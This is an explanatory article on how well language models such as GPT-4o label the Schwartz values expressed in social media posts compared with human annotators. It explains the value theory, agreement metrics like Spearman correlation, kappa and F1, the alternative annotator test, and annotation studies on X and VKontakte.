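# Do language models recover the values people see in social media posts?

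## What it means for a post to express a value

Value annotation is the task of judging which human values a piece of text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) showed several annotators (people who label posts) a post from the platform X, "Not every disability is visible!", slightly reworded to protect its author. All of them found that it strongly expresses universal concern, a commitment to equality, justice and protection for everyone, and that it does not express tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a strong reminder to be humble in drawing conclusions about other people's disabilities, while others saw much less of that in it.

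Researchers now put the same question to language models and compare the answers with people's. The comparison makes sense only if people and models are judging the same thing, and the phrase "expresses a value" is less precise than it looks. Epstein and colleagues define value expression as the extent to which a post "expresses attributes associated with a given value". This definition makes value expression a matter of degree but leaves open who decides which attributes a post has. In practice a reader decides, so value expression is the extent to which a post conveys a given value to a reader.

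### Schwartz's ten values and the later nineteen

The usual list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who published it in 1992 with ten entries. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the ten into nineteen and kept the original definition of basic values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. "Trans-situational" means the goal carries over from one setting to another. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which uses value labels to re-rank people's X feeds, gives the examples of obedience and honesty, which may matter among friends, colleagues or strangers. Norms and attitudes, by contrast, tend to belong to a particular context.

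"Varying in importance" means that people everywhere recognise roughly the same values but rank them differently. Schwartz expected the list to be close to universal because each value serves at least one need that all humans share: bodily needs, coordination with others, or the survival and welfare of the group. The list also extends beyond morality to include pleasure and ambition, whereas moral foundations theory, another framework for labelling posts, covers moral intuitions such as care, fairness and loyalty.

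| Original value | In short | Values in the refined theory | Value domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | self-direction in thought; self-direction in action | Openness to Change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | stimulation | Openness to Change |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | hedonism | between Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement |
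| Achievement | success by social standards | achievement | Self-Enhancement |
| Power | status, control over people and resources | dominance; resources; face (keeping one's public image) | Self-Enhancement, with face on the border of Conservation |
| Security | safety and stability of self and society | personal security; societal security | Conservation |
| Conformity | restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity | Conservation |
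| Tradition | respect for the customs of a culture or religion | tradition; humility | Conservation, with humility on the border of Self-Transcendence |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | caring; dependability | Self-Transcendence |
| Universalism | understanding and protection of all people and of nature | universal concern; preservation of nature; tolerance | Self-Transcendence |

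Some of the broad values combined distinct concerns. Security, for instance, covered both one's own safety and order in society. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany separated the two and found that societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while personal security did not predict it. Schwartz's older questionnaires counted modesty and contentment as signs of tradition, although his definition of tradition never mentioned them, and in many samples people's answers on modesty did not group with their answers on custom and religion. Schwartz and colleagues made humility a separate value. They then wrote a questionnaire with three items for each of the nineteen values and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries, whose answers supported the finer distinctions.

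In the refined theory, humility means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A reader who finds humility in the disability post because it warns against hasty judgement is arguably using the everyday meaning, so some of the disagreement over that post may be about the word "humility" rather than the post itself. Researchers also add a little to the confusion by often replacing Schwartz's terms with plainer ones. For example, the same value is called "universal concern" in one study and "equality" in another.

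### The value circle

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Two values are compatible if a single action can serve both. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. The order also reflects whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for others, and whether people pursue it to protect themselves from threat or to grow. Neighbouring values form four domains. Openness to Change, which covers new ideas, actions and experiences, lies opposite Conservation, which stresses order, self-restriction and the avoidance of change. Self-Enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests, lies opposite Self-Transcendence, which means setting those interests aside for the sake of others.

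The borders between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz and colleagues have long compared the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which people can divide into more or fewer named bands. Some disagreements between annotators are therefore smaller than others. If one reader chooses caring for a post, a second who chooses dependability is one step away on the circle, while a third who chooses dominance is on the opposite side. However, Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances between values may be unequal, so values drawn directly opposite each other may not be the ones in sharpest conflict. They also call the position of preservation of nature uncertain.

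The circle also doesn't directly predict which values will appear together in a text. Schwartz (2022) lists tradition against hedonism among the conflicts that people experience nearly everywhere. Yet tradition was 2.41 times as likely as chance would predict to appear in sentences that express hedonism in *ValuesML*, a dataset of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages that Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) built with the help of experts on values. This is probably because people write about festivals and national celebrations. Few sentences in the dataset express more than one value, and hedonism is among the rarest values, so the figure rests on a small number of cases. It still shows that a reader or a model isn't necessarily wrong to find two opposed values in one post.

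### Held values, topics and stance

A held value is one that matters to a person, and psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire. Each item in Schwartz's portrait questionnaires describes a person with a certain goal, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Posts don't include such ratings, and the values they express may differ from those the writer holds. A charity's press officer may write about compassion because they are paid to, and devout people post mostly about things other than religion.

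Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, tested whether the values people express match the values they hold across countries. They trained a classifier to find the ten Schwartz values in Reddit posts and applied it to forums from 32 countries. For each value, they compared the countries' scores with results from Schwartz's questionnaire. The average rank correlation was −0.03, where 1 means the same ranking of countries and 0 means no relation. Single values ranged from −0.31 for benevolence to 0.22 for tradition. The classifier's scores therefore cannot stand in for the questionnaire. The result does not prove that what people write is unrelated to what they value, because Reddit users are not a cross-section of their countries and the team worked partly from machine translations.

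The topic of a post is a better guide to its values, but a rough one. Borenstein and colleagues found achievement in a forum about résumés and tradition in forums about religion, but little expression of any value in forums on growing crystals or identifying fish. Annotators can also agree on what a post is about and still see different values in it, as they did with two posts in the X data. The first reported that an intense solar storm was about to reach the Earth. One annotator saw care for others in it, because its author was passing on useful information, while another thought of the northern lights and saw humility and an appreciation of nature. The second post told of a newly drafted American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator read it as a story about gratitude and labelled it with caring and dependability, while another read it as a story about success.

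Older methods that count words from a fixed dictionary have the same difficulty, since a word such as "party" may refer to politics or to a good time. Context also matters because values are abstract, and people pursue them through concrete actions that differ from place to place. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which Brazilians associated protecting the environment with saving water, while Britons associated it with recycling. A reader has to know what either action is for to see the value in a post about it.

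Stance is the attitude that a text takes towards a value. Borenstein and colleagues tell annotators that the sentence "I never went to church" expresses tradition, even though it contradicts that value, because it is about whether someone keeps a religious custom. They therefore trained two models. The relevance model estimates the probability that a text expresses each of the ten values, regardless of stance. Where that probability exceeds one half, the stance model estimates whether the text is for or against the value. The forums r/atheism and r/religion both scored high on tradition, and the average stance in both was negative. This is expected for r/atheism. The result for r/religion may mean that critics of religion post there too, or that the stance model makes mistakes, and the averages do not show which.

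*ValuesML* instead labels each value as attained or constrained, depending on whether the text presents it as fulfilled or as threatened and thwarted. The experts had considered recording positive and negative framing, but pilot tests suggested that attainment was the more informative distinction. A text can take a positive stance towards a value and still receive the label "constrained". For example, a politician who warns of rising crime favours security but describes it as lacking. Security was the only value that the experts marked more often as constrained than as attained, which Scharfbillig and colleagues link to the prominence of threats in political language.

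Borenstein's annotators were to choose the stance "negative" both when a sentence opposes a value and when it describes someone disregarding it. One Reddit comment points out that a police report describes a man beating his girlfriend. It is labeled "conformity, negative", although its author is more likely condemning the man than conformity.

### What a language model does when it rates a post

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. To get a rating, a researcher gives the model the post and written instructions, called a prompt, and the model generates an answer piece by piece. A zero-shot model works from the instructions alone, without any posts that people have already labelled.

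Epstein and colleagues wrote a prompt of this kind for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and used it to select posts for their dataset. The prompt lists nineteen concepts, one for each value in the refined theory, with Schwartz's definition and a few illustrations of each. For tradition, the definition is maintaining and preserving cultural, family or religious traditions, and the illustrations include following the customs of one's family or religion. The model then rates how strongly the post reflects each concept, using whole numbers from 0 to 6, and gives its nineteen ratings as a list. A 0 means that the post does not reflect the concept at all, a 1 that it reflects it a little bit, and a 6 that it reflects it strongly. The numbers from 2 to 5 have no description. A concept counts as reflected if the message "either supports or opposes the concept".

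For the disability post, scores of 6 for universal concern and 0 for tradition would match the annotators' scores, but no single score for humility could match them all because the annotators disagreed on it.

The ratings measure how much a post has to do with a value, whether the post supports or opposes it. A post praising family customs and one attacking them can therefore both score 6 on tradition. Showing people more posts in favour of tradition would require a separate label for stance.

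The examples in the prompt also describe what a person wants, such as "wanting to be wealthy" or wanting to be the most influential member of any group. They are much like the portraits in Schwartz's questionnaires, which measure the values people hold. The prompt has no rule for how a rater, human or machine, should apply these descriptions of a person to a post. The author of a post may want to be wealthy, may be writing about someone who does, or may be mocking the wish, and the rater must decide how much each of these counts.

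Other procedures define expressing a value differently. Borenstein's relevance model estimates the probability that a value is present, which can be high even when the value is only faintly expressed. The guidelines for *ValuesML*, by Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues (2024), in *Values in News and Political Manifestos*, instruct annotators to look for the most prominent value in a passage and warn them against marking every value that might be relevant. An expert following those guidelines might label the disability post only with universal concern. Someone using the 0 to 6 scale might also give it a 2 for humility without contradicting the expert.

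### Recognising a value, holding it and acting on it

A model's rating of a post is also separate from any values the model itself favours. Recognising a value in a text does not require holding it, which means ranking it above other values, or acting on it, which means giving something up for it when the two conflict. A person without religion, for example, can tell that a christening announcement expresses tradition.

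*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured all three in models from 2024 and 2025. The team collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, two language models wrote possible actions to fit each of the ten Schwartz values, and the team turned these into 15,000 four-choice questions. To test recognition, the team named a value and asked which action fitted it best. Four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, close to the 91.3% that two human experts reached on a sample of 50 questions.

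The team also let ten models choose freely among the actions and compared the values behind those choices with the same models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. The correlation averaged 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each profile has just ten values, so any single correlation is imprecise. Humans showed a gap too, and the correlation for 47 participants was 0.41. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), a study of six language models, likewise found that their stated values were a poor guide to their actions, and that the size of the gap varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

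How well the models recognised a value did not match how strongly they endorsed it either. On the questionnaire they consistently put benevolence near the top and achievement near the bottom, but they were worst at recognising these two values, at about 83.5%.

Huang and colleagues then asked four of the models to answer as a person who strongly holds the named value. Accuracy fell, even though the correct option stayed the same. It fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. They attribute this to a reluctance to play the role. A more charitable explanation is that someone who cares a great deal about achievement also cares about other things and sometimes puts them first.

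The 88.7% figure comes from a test in which every action was written to fit one value, and the model only had to pick that value out from three others. People don't write ordinary posts with a list of values in mind, so the figure doesn't predict how well models label those posts.

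## How agreement between a model and people is measured

Ordinary posts have no established correct labels, so researchers compare a model's labels with those of readers. These labels are mainly either ratings on a scale or answers to a yes-or-no question about each value. Epstein and colleagues, for example, had people rate the nineteen values of the refined theory from 0 to 6. The choice of measure matters because two readings of a post can look nearly identical on one measure and unrelated on another.

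### Correlation across the nineteen ratings of one post

Spearman correlation compares the order in which two raters place the values. For each rater, the researcher replaces the nineteen ratings with their ranks, giving tied ratings the average of the ranks they occupy. The correlation ρ is then

ρ = covariance of the two lists of ranks / product of their standard deviations

The rank correlation ρ runs from 1, when two sets of ratings put the values in the same order, to −1, when the order is reversed. Epstein and colleagues compute ρ for each post and then average over posts. They chose it partly because people use rating scales differently. If one reader rates caring 2, tolerance 1 and everything else 0, and another rates them 6, 3 and 0, the correlation is 1.

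The same property hides exaggeration, since a model can answer 6 wherever readers answer 2 without lowering its correlation with them. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, therefore treats correlation as a measure of association, not absolute agreement.

Rank correlation causes more trouble with posts that express few values. Suppose one reader gives caring a 1 and the other eighteen values a 0, while a second reader gives the single 1 to dependability. They agree on seventeen of the nineteen values and differ by one point on the other two. In each list the zeros share rank 9.5 and the 1 has rank 19, so the correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. It would be the same if the second reader had chosen dominance, on the far side of the value circle, because the correlation ignores which values are neighbours. If the second reader had given a 1 to both caring and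 dependability, the correlation would be 0.69.

When both raters give all zeros, the correlation formula divides by zero and the post is left out of the average, even though the raters agree completely. For these reasons, Epstein and colleagues call their correlations a lower bound on the real agreement. But the formula also fails when only one rater gives all zeros. If a reader sees no values in a post and a model sees six, leaving the post out hides a disagreement. The average is therefore a lower bound only if such cases are rare enough.

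### Error against the consensus label

Mean absolute error keeps to the original scale. The consensus label is the average of the annotators' ratings of one post for one value, which Epstein and colleagues round to the nearest whole number. The model's error is the distance between its rating and that label, averaged over posts. For people, they compare each of the *k* annotators of a post with the mean of the other *k* − 1:

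average person's error = (1/k) × sum of |own rating − mean of the others' ratings|

Suppose four people rate a post 0, 0, 2 and 6 for humility, and each person's error is the distance between their rating and the average of the other three. The two people who answered 0 are each off by 2.67, the person who answered 2 has no error, and the person who answered 6 is off by 5.33. The average error is therefore 2.67. A model that answers 0 to every post without reading it is compared with the average of all four ratings, which is 2. Its error is 2, which is smaller than the average person's.

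Part of this advantage is arithmetic. A person's rating is always *k*/(*k* − 1) times as far from the mean of the other ratings as from the mean of all *k* ratings, which is a third farther with four raters and a fifth farther with six. If the people in the example were compared with the mean of all the ratings, as the model is, their average error would be 2, the same as the model's.

The rest comes from averaging. The mean lies in the middle of the ratings, often far from the rating of a reader with a definite view. A model that answered 2 would have no error, although only one of the four readers gave that answer. A model can therefore be closer to the crowd than a person is just because it has learned where averages tend to fall. To show that it reads the posts, its ratings have to rise and fall with the consensus from post to post, and its error has to be clearly below the lowest error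 possible from giving every post the same rating.

This check matters most for values that readers rarely see in posts. If the consensus for a value is 3 on five posts out of a hundred and 0 on the rest, a model that always answers 0 has an error of just 0.15, even though it misses every post that expresses the value. If the consensus were 3 on half the posts, the same model's error would be 1.5. Before rounding, the error of a model that always answers 0 equals the value's average rating. In the X data, personal security averaged 0.21 on posts that GPT-4o had not identified as expressing it, so answering 0 to all of them would give an error of about 0.2. Personal security also has the smallest errors in the study, both for people and for the model.

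### Yes-or-no labels

Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. For each post, the researcher takes the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer, and averages these shares to get the observed agreement P. The expected agreement E is the sum of the squared overall shares of "yes" and "no". Kappa is then

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

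Suppose three annotators judge whether each of ten posts expresses a given value. All three say "yes" to four posts and "no" to another four. They split on the last two, with two "yes" answers for one post and one for the other. On each split post, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so P, the average share of pairs that agree, is 0.87. Half of all the answers are "yes", so E, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.5, and kappa is 0.73.

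If all three annotators see a rarer value in one post, none sees it in seven, and only one sees it in each of the last two, P is still 0.87. But "yes" makes up only a sixth of the answers, so E rises to 0.72 and kappa falls to 0.52. When a value is rare, the answers on a few posts can change kappa a lot. If the annotators had all answered "no" to the one post where they all said "yes", P would stay the same, but kappa would be −0.07.

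James describes two alternatives, Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one answer dominates. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with missing ratings, and on a 0 to 6 scale it can treat a one-point difference as smaller than a five-point difference.

To compare a model with a group, researchers often use the majority label, the answer that more than half of the annotators gave. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" labels that the majority supports. Recall is the share of the majority's "yes" labels that the model finds. F1 combines them:

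F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If most experts see a value in 20 of 200 posts, and a model assigns it to 40, including 18 of those 20, then precision is 0.45, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.60. High recall with low precision is typical of over-attribution, which means labelling posts with values that most annotators do not see in them. Accuracy alone would not reveal this pattern, because the model is right about 88% of the posts, while a model that always answered "no" would be right about 90%.

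F1 instead overstates how well models do on common values. When the majority sees a value in half the posts, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. For the value found in 20 of 200 posts, the same model would have an F1 of 0.18. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, a study of posts from the Russian network VKontakte, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) count an F1 between 0.50 and 0.70 as moderate reliability, but whether that description is fair depends on how common the value is.

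Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also miss the majority label, so readers can't tell whether a model's F1 of 0.60 is good without a human score to compare it with. That score should come from someone outside the panel, because panel members help to make the majority. With three annotators, the average member matches the majority on every unanimous post and on two-thirds of the split ones.

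Researchers can also compute kappa across repeated answers from one model, but this measures the model's consistency rather than its agreement with people. Milkova and Rudnev asked three experts, crowd workers and ChatGPT whether a post expressed any value, and repeated the question three times for ChatGPT. Kappa was 0.95 across the ChatGPT runs, 0.53 among the experts and 0.44 among the crowd workers. Despite its higher consistency, ChatGPT matched the experts' majority label no better than the crowd workers did, with an F1 of 0.65 for both.

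For the ten separate values, the two researchers used the remaining inconsistency in GPT-4's answers to make soft labels. They asked the model about each post five times and gave each value a number between 0 and 1, based on how often the model found it. Four or five "yes" answers gave a label of 1, three gave 0.6, and two or fewer gave 0.

### Distance on the value circle

Kappa and F1 treat every wrong value as equally wrong. Milkova and Rudnev add a measure that counts mistaking a value for a similar one as a smaller error. They place the ten original values at equal intervals on a circle with a radius of 0.5, so that neighbours such as tradition and conformity are 0.31 apart and opposites are 1 apart. A post's position is the average position of the values a rater found in it, and the disagreement between two raters is the straight-line distance between their positions. If one rater finds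 only tradition in a post and another finds only conformity, they differ by 0.31, whereas on a yes-or-no count they would disagree about both values.

Two raters who each picked one of the ten values at random would be 0.63 apart on average, which gives a baseline for judging these distances. The chance distance is smaller for raters who pick several values, because they land nearer the centre.

Averaging also creates false agreement. If a rater finds two opposite values in a post, the average of the values' positions is the centre of the circle. If a second rater finds a different pair of opposites, the average is also the centre, so the distance between the two raters is 0 even though they have no value in common. Posts do sometimes express opposed values, so a small distance is best read together with the labels.

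### Comparing a model with one person, with the consensus, and people with each other

An agreement score also depends on whether a researcher compares a model with one person, a model with the consensus of several people, or one person with another. These scores are not interchangeable, because averaging several people's ratings cancels out much of what is peculiar to each of them.

A simple calculation shows how much averaging readers' ratings raises the correlation. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part that all readers share and a personal part that is independent from reader to reader, and that two readers correlate at *r* = 0.20, about the level among Epstein's annotators. A language model that reports the shared part perfectly would then correlate with a single reader at √r, or about 0.45. Its correlation with the average of *n* readers would be √r / √(r + (1 − r)/n), or about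 0.75 for five readers.

| Compared with | A model that reports the shared part perfectly | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| The average of five people | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The same model scores 0.45 or 0.75, depending on the comparison. Comparing its correlation of 0.75 with the consensus to the 0.20 between two people would make it look nearly four times as good as a person, but much of that gap comes from averaging. Comparisons within a row are fairer, though they still favor the model because a person's ratings include a personal part that the model's lack. Real ratings fit this picture only loosely, particularly when the correlation is calculated across the nineteen ratings of one post, but averaging raises the correlation there too.

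### The ceiling on agreement

The ceiling on agreement is the highest score that any model could reach against a given set of labels. It can be higher than the agreement between annotators, though people often assume the two are equal, because a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. In the table, two people correlate at 0.20, while a model that captures only what they share correlates with each of them at 0.45. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reached the same conclusion from simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

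The ceiling of 0.45 applies only to a model that gives every reader the same answer. A model that adapts to individual readers might do better, depending on why their ratings differ. Some differences may come from stable ways of reading, such as a habit of seeing humility in any warning against hasty judgement. Others may come from inattention, or from a choice between 2 and 3 that the same person would make differently tomorrow. A single round of ratings can't show which differences are stable.

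Repeat ratings by the same person can show how much of the difference between people's ratings is stable and how much is noise. If people's ratings of the same posts on two occasions correlated at only 0.20, no better than the ratings of two strangers, the personal differences would be noise and no model could learn them. If they correlated at 0.60, a model that knew each reader's stable way of reading could reach a correlation of √0.60, or 0.77, with that reader's ratings. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue for using repeat ratings in this way and find that language-processing researchers very rarely report them. Practice seems to have changed little, since few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) measured this kind of consistency.

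The available examples come from other tasks. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated some images twice. The correlation between an annotator's first and second ratings was 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators. Under the simple model above, nearly two-thirds of the disagreement between annotators would come from momentary variation and the rest from stable differences between people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who compared pairs of texts changed their own ratings by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but agreed moderately with each other, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69.

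Repeat ratings can also differ because annotators have changed their standards. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated 250 texts, including many on which they had disagreed. Each annotator's new ratings correlated only moderately with their first ones, and in the second round the two agreed with each other (0.68) more than either agreed with their own first ratings. Their standards had apparently converged, in which case the low self-agreement doesn't measure carelessness.

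### When a model may replace an annotator

None of these measures specifies how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal rule. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how close the model and that person are to the remaining annotators on each item. For categories, closeness is the share of matching labels; for ratings, it is the root mean squared difference, which gives large gaps more weight. The model's advantage probability is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person left out. That person gets a corresponding score, and ties count for both.

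The model beats an annotator if its score is significantly higher than the annotator's score minus a margin ε. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is than the annotator, and the suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

On the post with ratings of 0, 0, 2 and 6, the model that always answers 0 ties with the two people who answered 0, loses to the person who answered 2, and beats the person who answered 6. So it does at least as well as three of the four people, again without reading anything. Over many posts, a constant answer should lose its advantage unless nearly all the posts have the same label. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which 89% of the majority scores are 5. A model that always answered 5 would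 pass because of the ties. They correct for this by giving more weight to items with rare labels. Value labels need the same correction, because for many values most posts are rated 0.

They also prove that the ideal candidate under their rule always predicts the majority label or, for ratings, the mean. This candidate has an advantage probability of 1 over every annotator. The test therefore rewards a model for matching the group's majority or average answer, which suits a researcher who wants one label per post. It provides little evidence about whether the model can reproduce the reading of the person who answered 6.

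The rule also assumes that the same people label many of the same items. Epstein's data don't fit this assumption, because more than a thousand people each rated 30 randomly chosen posts. Omar and colleagues designed their successor test for such cases. It repeatedly draws a random sample of posts with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the model's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. By default, the model may increase the annotators' disagreement by up to a tenth. For example, if alpha is 0.30 before the swap, disagreement is 0.70 and the margin is 0.07, so alpha after the swap has to stay above 0.23. The model passes if it stays within the margin in at least 95% of the draws.

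The team tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed the test. None of the datasets concerns Schwartz values. The closest is a collection of moral judgements on real-life anecdotes, where human alpha was 0.38 and swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45. One image dataset had independently known correct answers, so the team could use it to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

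Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Epstein's annotators had an average correlation of 0.201, but this is a Spearman correlation across values, not an alpha, so it doesn't establish whether their ratings meet that threshold. A model can also pass overall while fitting one group of readers badly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the test used all the annotators together, but three of them failed among Latinx annotators when the team tested 13 demographic groups separately.

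## How people judge the values in posts, and how far they agree

A model's score on this task depends on the human labels it is measured against, and researchers have collected those labels in very different ways. Epstein and colleagues used ordinary American readers, while Milkova and Rudnev relied mainly on experts. In both studies, a language model influenced which posts people saw.

### From 281 feeds to 5,211 posts

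In May 2024, Epstein and colleagues recruited 281 X users in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They matched the group to the US population on age, ethnicity, gender and party, although the oldest age group was 17 people short. Each participant installed a browser extension that downloaded posts from their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills, and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. On average, each participant contributed 207 "For You" posts and 776 "Following" posts. The team then cut the collection down in stages.

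| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from the feeds | 265,442 |
| Unique posts with English text | 151,740 |
| Public posts that the team could show with their context | 142,652 |
| Comprehensible, according to GPT-4o | 89,383 |
| Suitable for annotators to read, according to GPT-4o | 87,446 |
| Sampled for annotation | 5,227 |
| Rated by at least one person in the final dataset | 5,211 |

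GPT-4o scored each post's comprehensibility from 0 to 3, based on whether it was readable, coherent and self-contained and whether it looked like spam. The team kept only posts that scored 3. Three of the researchers checked this filter by reading 200 posts. They were unanimous about only 133, and on a balanced subset the filter matched their majority verdict 70% of the time. Some of the disagreement about values probably comes from disagreement about whether a post makes sense, since even researchers working from a shared codebook disagreed about that.

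GPT-4o then rated the remaining posts for the nineteen values on the 0 to 6 scale, and the team counted a value as present if it scored 4 or more. For each user and each value, they drew one post containing that value from the user's feeds. A purely random draw would have produced few posts for the rarer values and taken most of the sample from people with long feeds. To make up for the missing older participants, the team repeated the draw for 17 of the people over 55.

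### Training, a test and a tree of values

Of the 1,276 people who began the rating survey, 1,079 passed two attention checks and gave a full set of ratings. Participants first practised on four invented posts that each clearly expressed particular values, and could not continue until they had chosen the right answers. They then took a test on four posts that an earlier study had found to be clear cases for or against two values, face and self-direction in action. Anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to stop.

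The test was easy to pass. If each question came down to yes or no, someone guessing at random would pass 69% of the time. The test also covered only two of the nineteen values, so passing it doesn't show that a person had learned, for example, Schwartz's narrow definition of humility.

Each person then rated 30 randomly chosen posts. The whole survey took about an hour and paid $15 an hour. To avoid asking nineteen questions about every post, the team arranged the values in a tree. Annotators first judged the broad groups of values, and were asked about the values within a group only if they had marked that group as expressed. For example, someone who saw no Conservation in a post about a family dinner would not be asked about tradition, which would count as absent.

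The tree saves time, but it also makes the ratings depend on each other. If one reader marks Self-Transcendence as expressed and another does not, they can differ on all five of its values. Two readers who both skip the group agree on all five without having considered any of them separately. The tree also has to put a value on the border between groups, such as humility, under just one of them, so a reader who would have recognised humility may never be asked about it. GPT-4o rated all nineteen values at once, without a tree, so some of the mismatch between the model and people could come from this difference in format.

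The survey produced 32,370 annotations. In each, one person rated one post on all nineteen values, so the dataset holds about 615,000 ratings. The median post had six raters.

### How far ordinary readers agree

Two people's ratings of the same post had an average Spearman correlation of 0.201. The average correlation between one person's ratings and the consensus of the post's other readers was 0.260, and it tended to be higher when the consensus included more readers.

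Under the simple model of shared and personal parts, the correlation between one person and the average of five others would be higher, about 0.33. Rounding may explain some of the shortfall. If two of five readers rate a value 1 and the other three rate it 0, the average of 0.4 rounds to 0, so the consensus misses a faint expression of the value that two readers noticed.

Rank correlation understates agreement on posts that express few values, but readers' ratings also differed widely in points. On the 1,496 posts that Epstein and colleagues set aside for testing, a person's rating differed from the mean of the others' ratings by 1.11 points on average. That is a large difference because most ratings were near the bottom of the scale. On posts that the team had not chosen for a given value, the average rating for that value was below 1 for sixteen of the nineteen values.

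Epstein and colleagues conclude that people perceive posts and values differently, noting that annotators still disagreed after being trained and tested. Annotators' comments support this conclusion for some posts, such as the one about the solar storm. But the test was easy and the task took an hour, so misunderstood definitions and fatigue could also explain some of the disagreement. The annotators did not rate the same posts twice, so the overall agreement figure can't separate these causes.

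### Two ways of asking experts

Milkova and Rudnev began with a million random VKontakte user numbers, of which about 156,000 led to profiles with public posts. They removed spam and posts by organisations, then used classifiers to select posts that expressed some value or concerned politics. The classifiers selected 1.1 million posts, about 31% of those that had passed the spam filter. Experts then labelled small samples for the ten original Schwartz values.

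In one round, three experts judged one value at a time by answering the question "Do these posts express the value of X?" Each value had its own set of 200 posts. The researchers hoped this would make the work less demanding and the judgements more focused, but agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged only 0.30 across the ten values. In a later round, three different experts read 1,000 posts and could assign several values to each. Their overall kappa was 0.60.

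The average kappa across the ten values was 0.30 in the earlier round and 0.49 in the later one, so agreement did not double. The later round's 0.60 is a single overall kappa, which probably pools the answers for all ten values. Pooling gives annotators credit for knowing that some values are more common than others. Suppose that annotators answer at random, but say "yes" to benevolence for 60% of posts and to power for 5%. Kappa is 0 for each value, but 0.34 when the answers for the two values are pooled. The values in the later round were also unevenly spread, since most of the experts saw Self-Transcendence in 592 of the 1,000 posts and Self-Enhancement in only 145.

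The change of question is a plausible cause of the rise from 0.30 to 0.49. For example, someone might post that they keep a religious fast because their grandmother insists on it. An expert asked only about conformity has to decide how much of it is enough for a "yes", and three experts may set different thresholds. With all ten values available, each of them can choose tradition and leave conformity out. Milkova and Rudnev similarly suggest that a "no" in the single-value round may sometimes have meant that a related value fitted better.

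The posts were different too. In the single-value round, GPT-4 found the value being judged in 735 of the 2,000 cases, or 37%. In the 20,000 posts that the team used to train its own model, GPT-4 found each value in 16% of posts on average. The single-value sets therefore seem to have included extra posts that might express each value. If many of these were borderline, they would have lowered agreement. But a more even split between "yes" and "no" raises kappa for the same share of matching answers, so the choice of posts could have moved the result in either direction.

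The change of experts is a third possible cause, because one unusually strict person on a panel of three can lower the kappa for every value. Separating these causes would require the same experts to answer both kinds of question about the same posts.

Combining the ten values into the four value domains raised agreement a little further. The overall kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.61 and the average of the separate kappas from 0.49 to 0.56, though Milkova and Rudnev call the increase substantial. Most of the experts' disagreement was therefore not over which value to choose within a domain.

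The experts' 0.60 and the 0.20 from X measure different things on different posts, so they are not evidence that experts agree three times as well as ordinary readers. Experts and crowd workers can be compared more fairly on the earlier VKontakte question of whether a post expressed any value at all, where the experts' kappa was only modestly higher.

Crowd workers also often judged that posts about politics, pride in one's children or the enjoyment of life expressed no value, when experts judged that they did. A model that labels a proud parent's post as expressing a value would therefore tend to match the experts' labels but not the crowd workers'.

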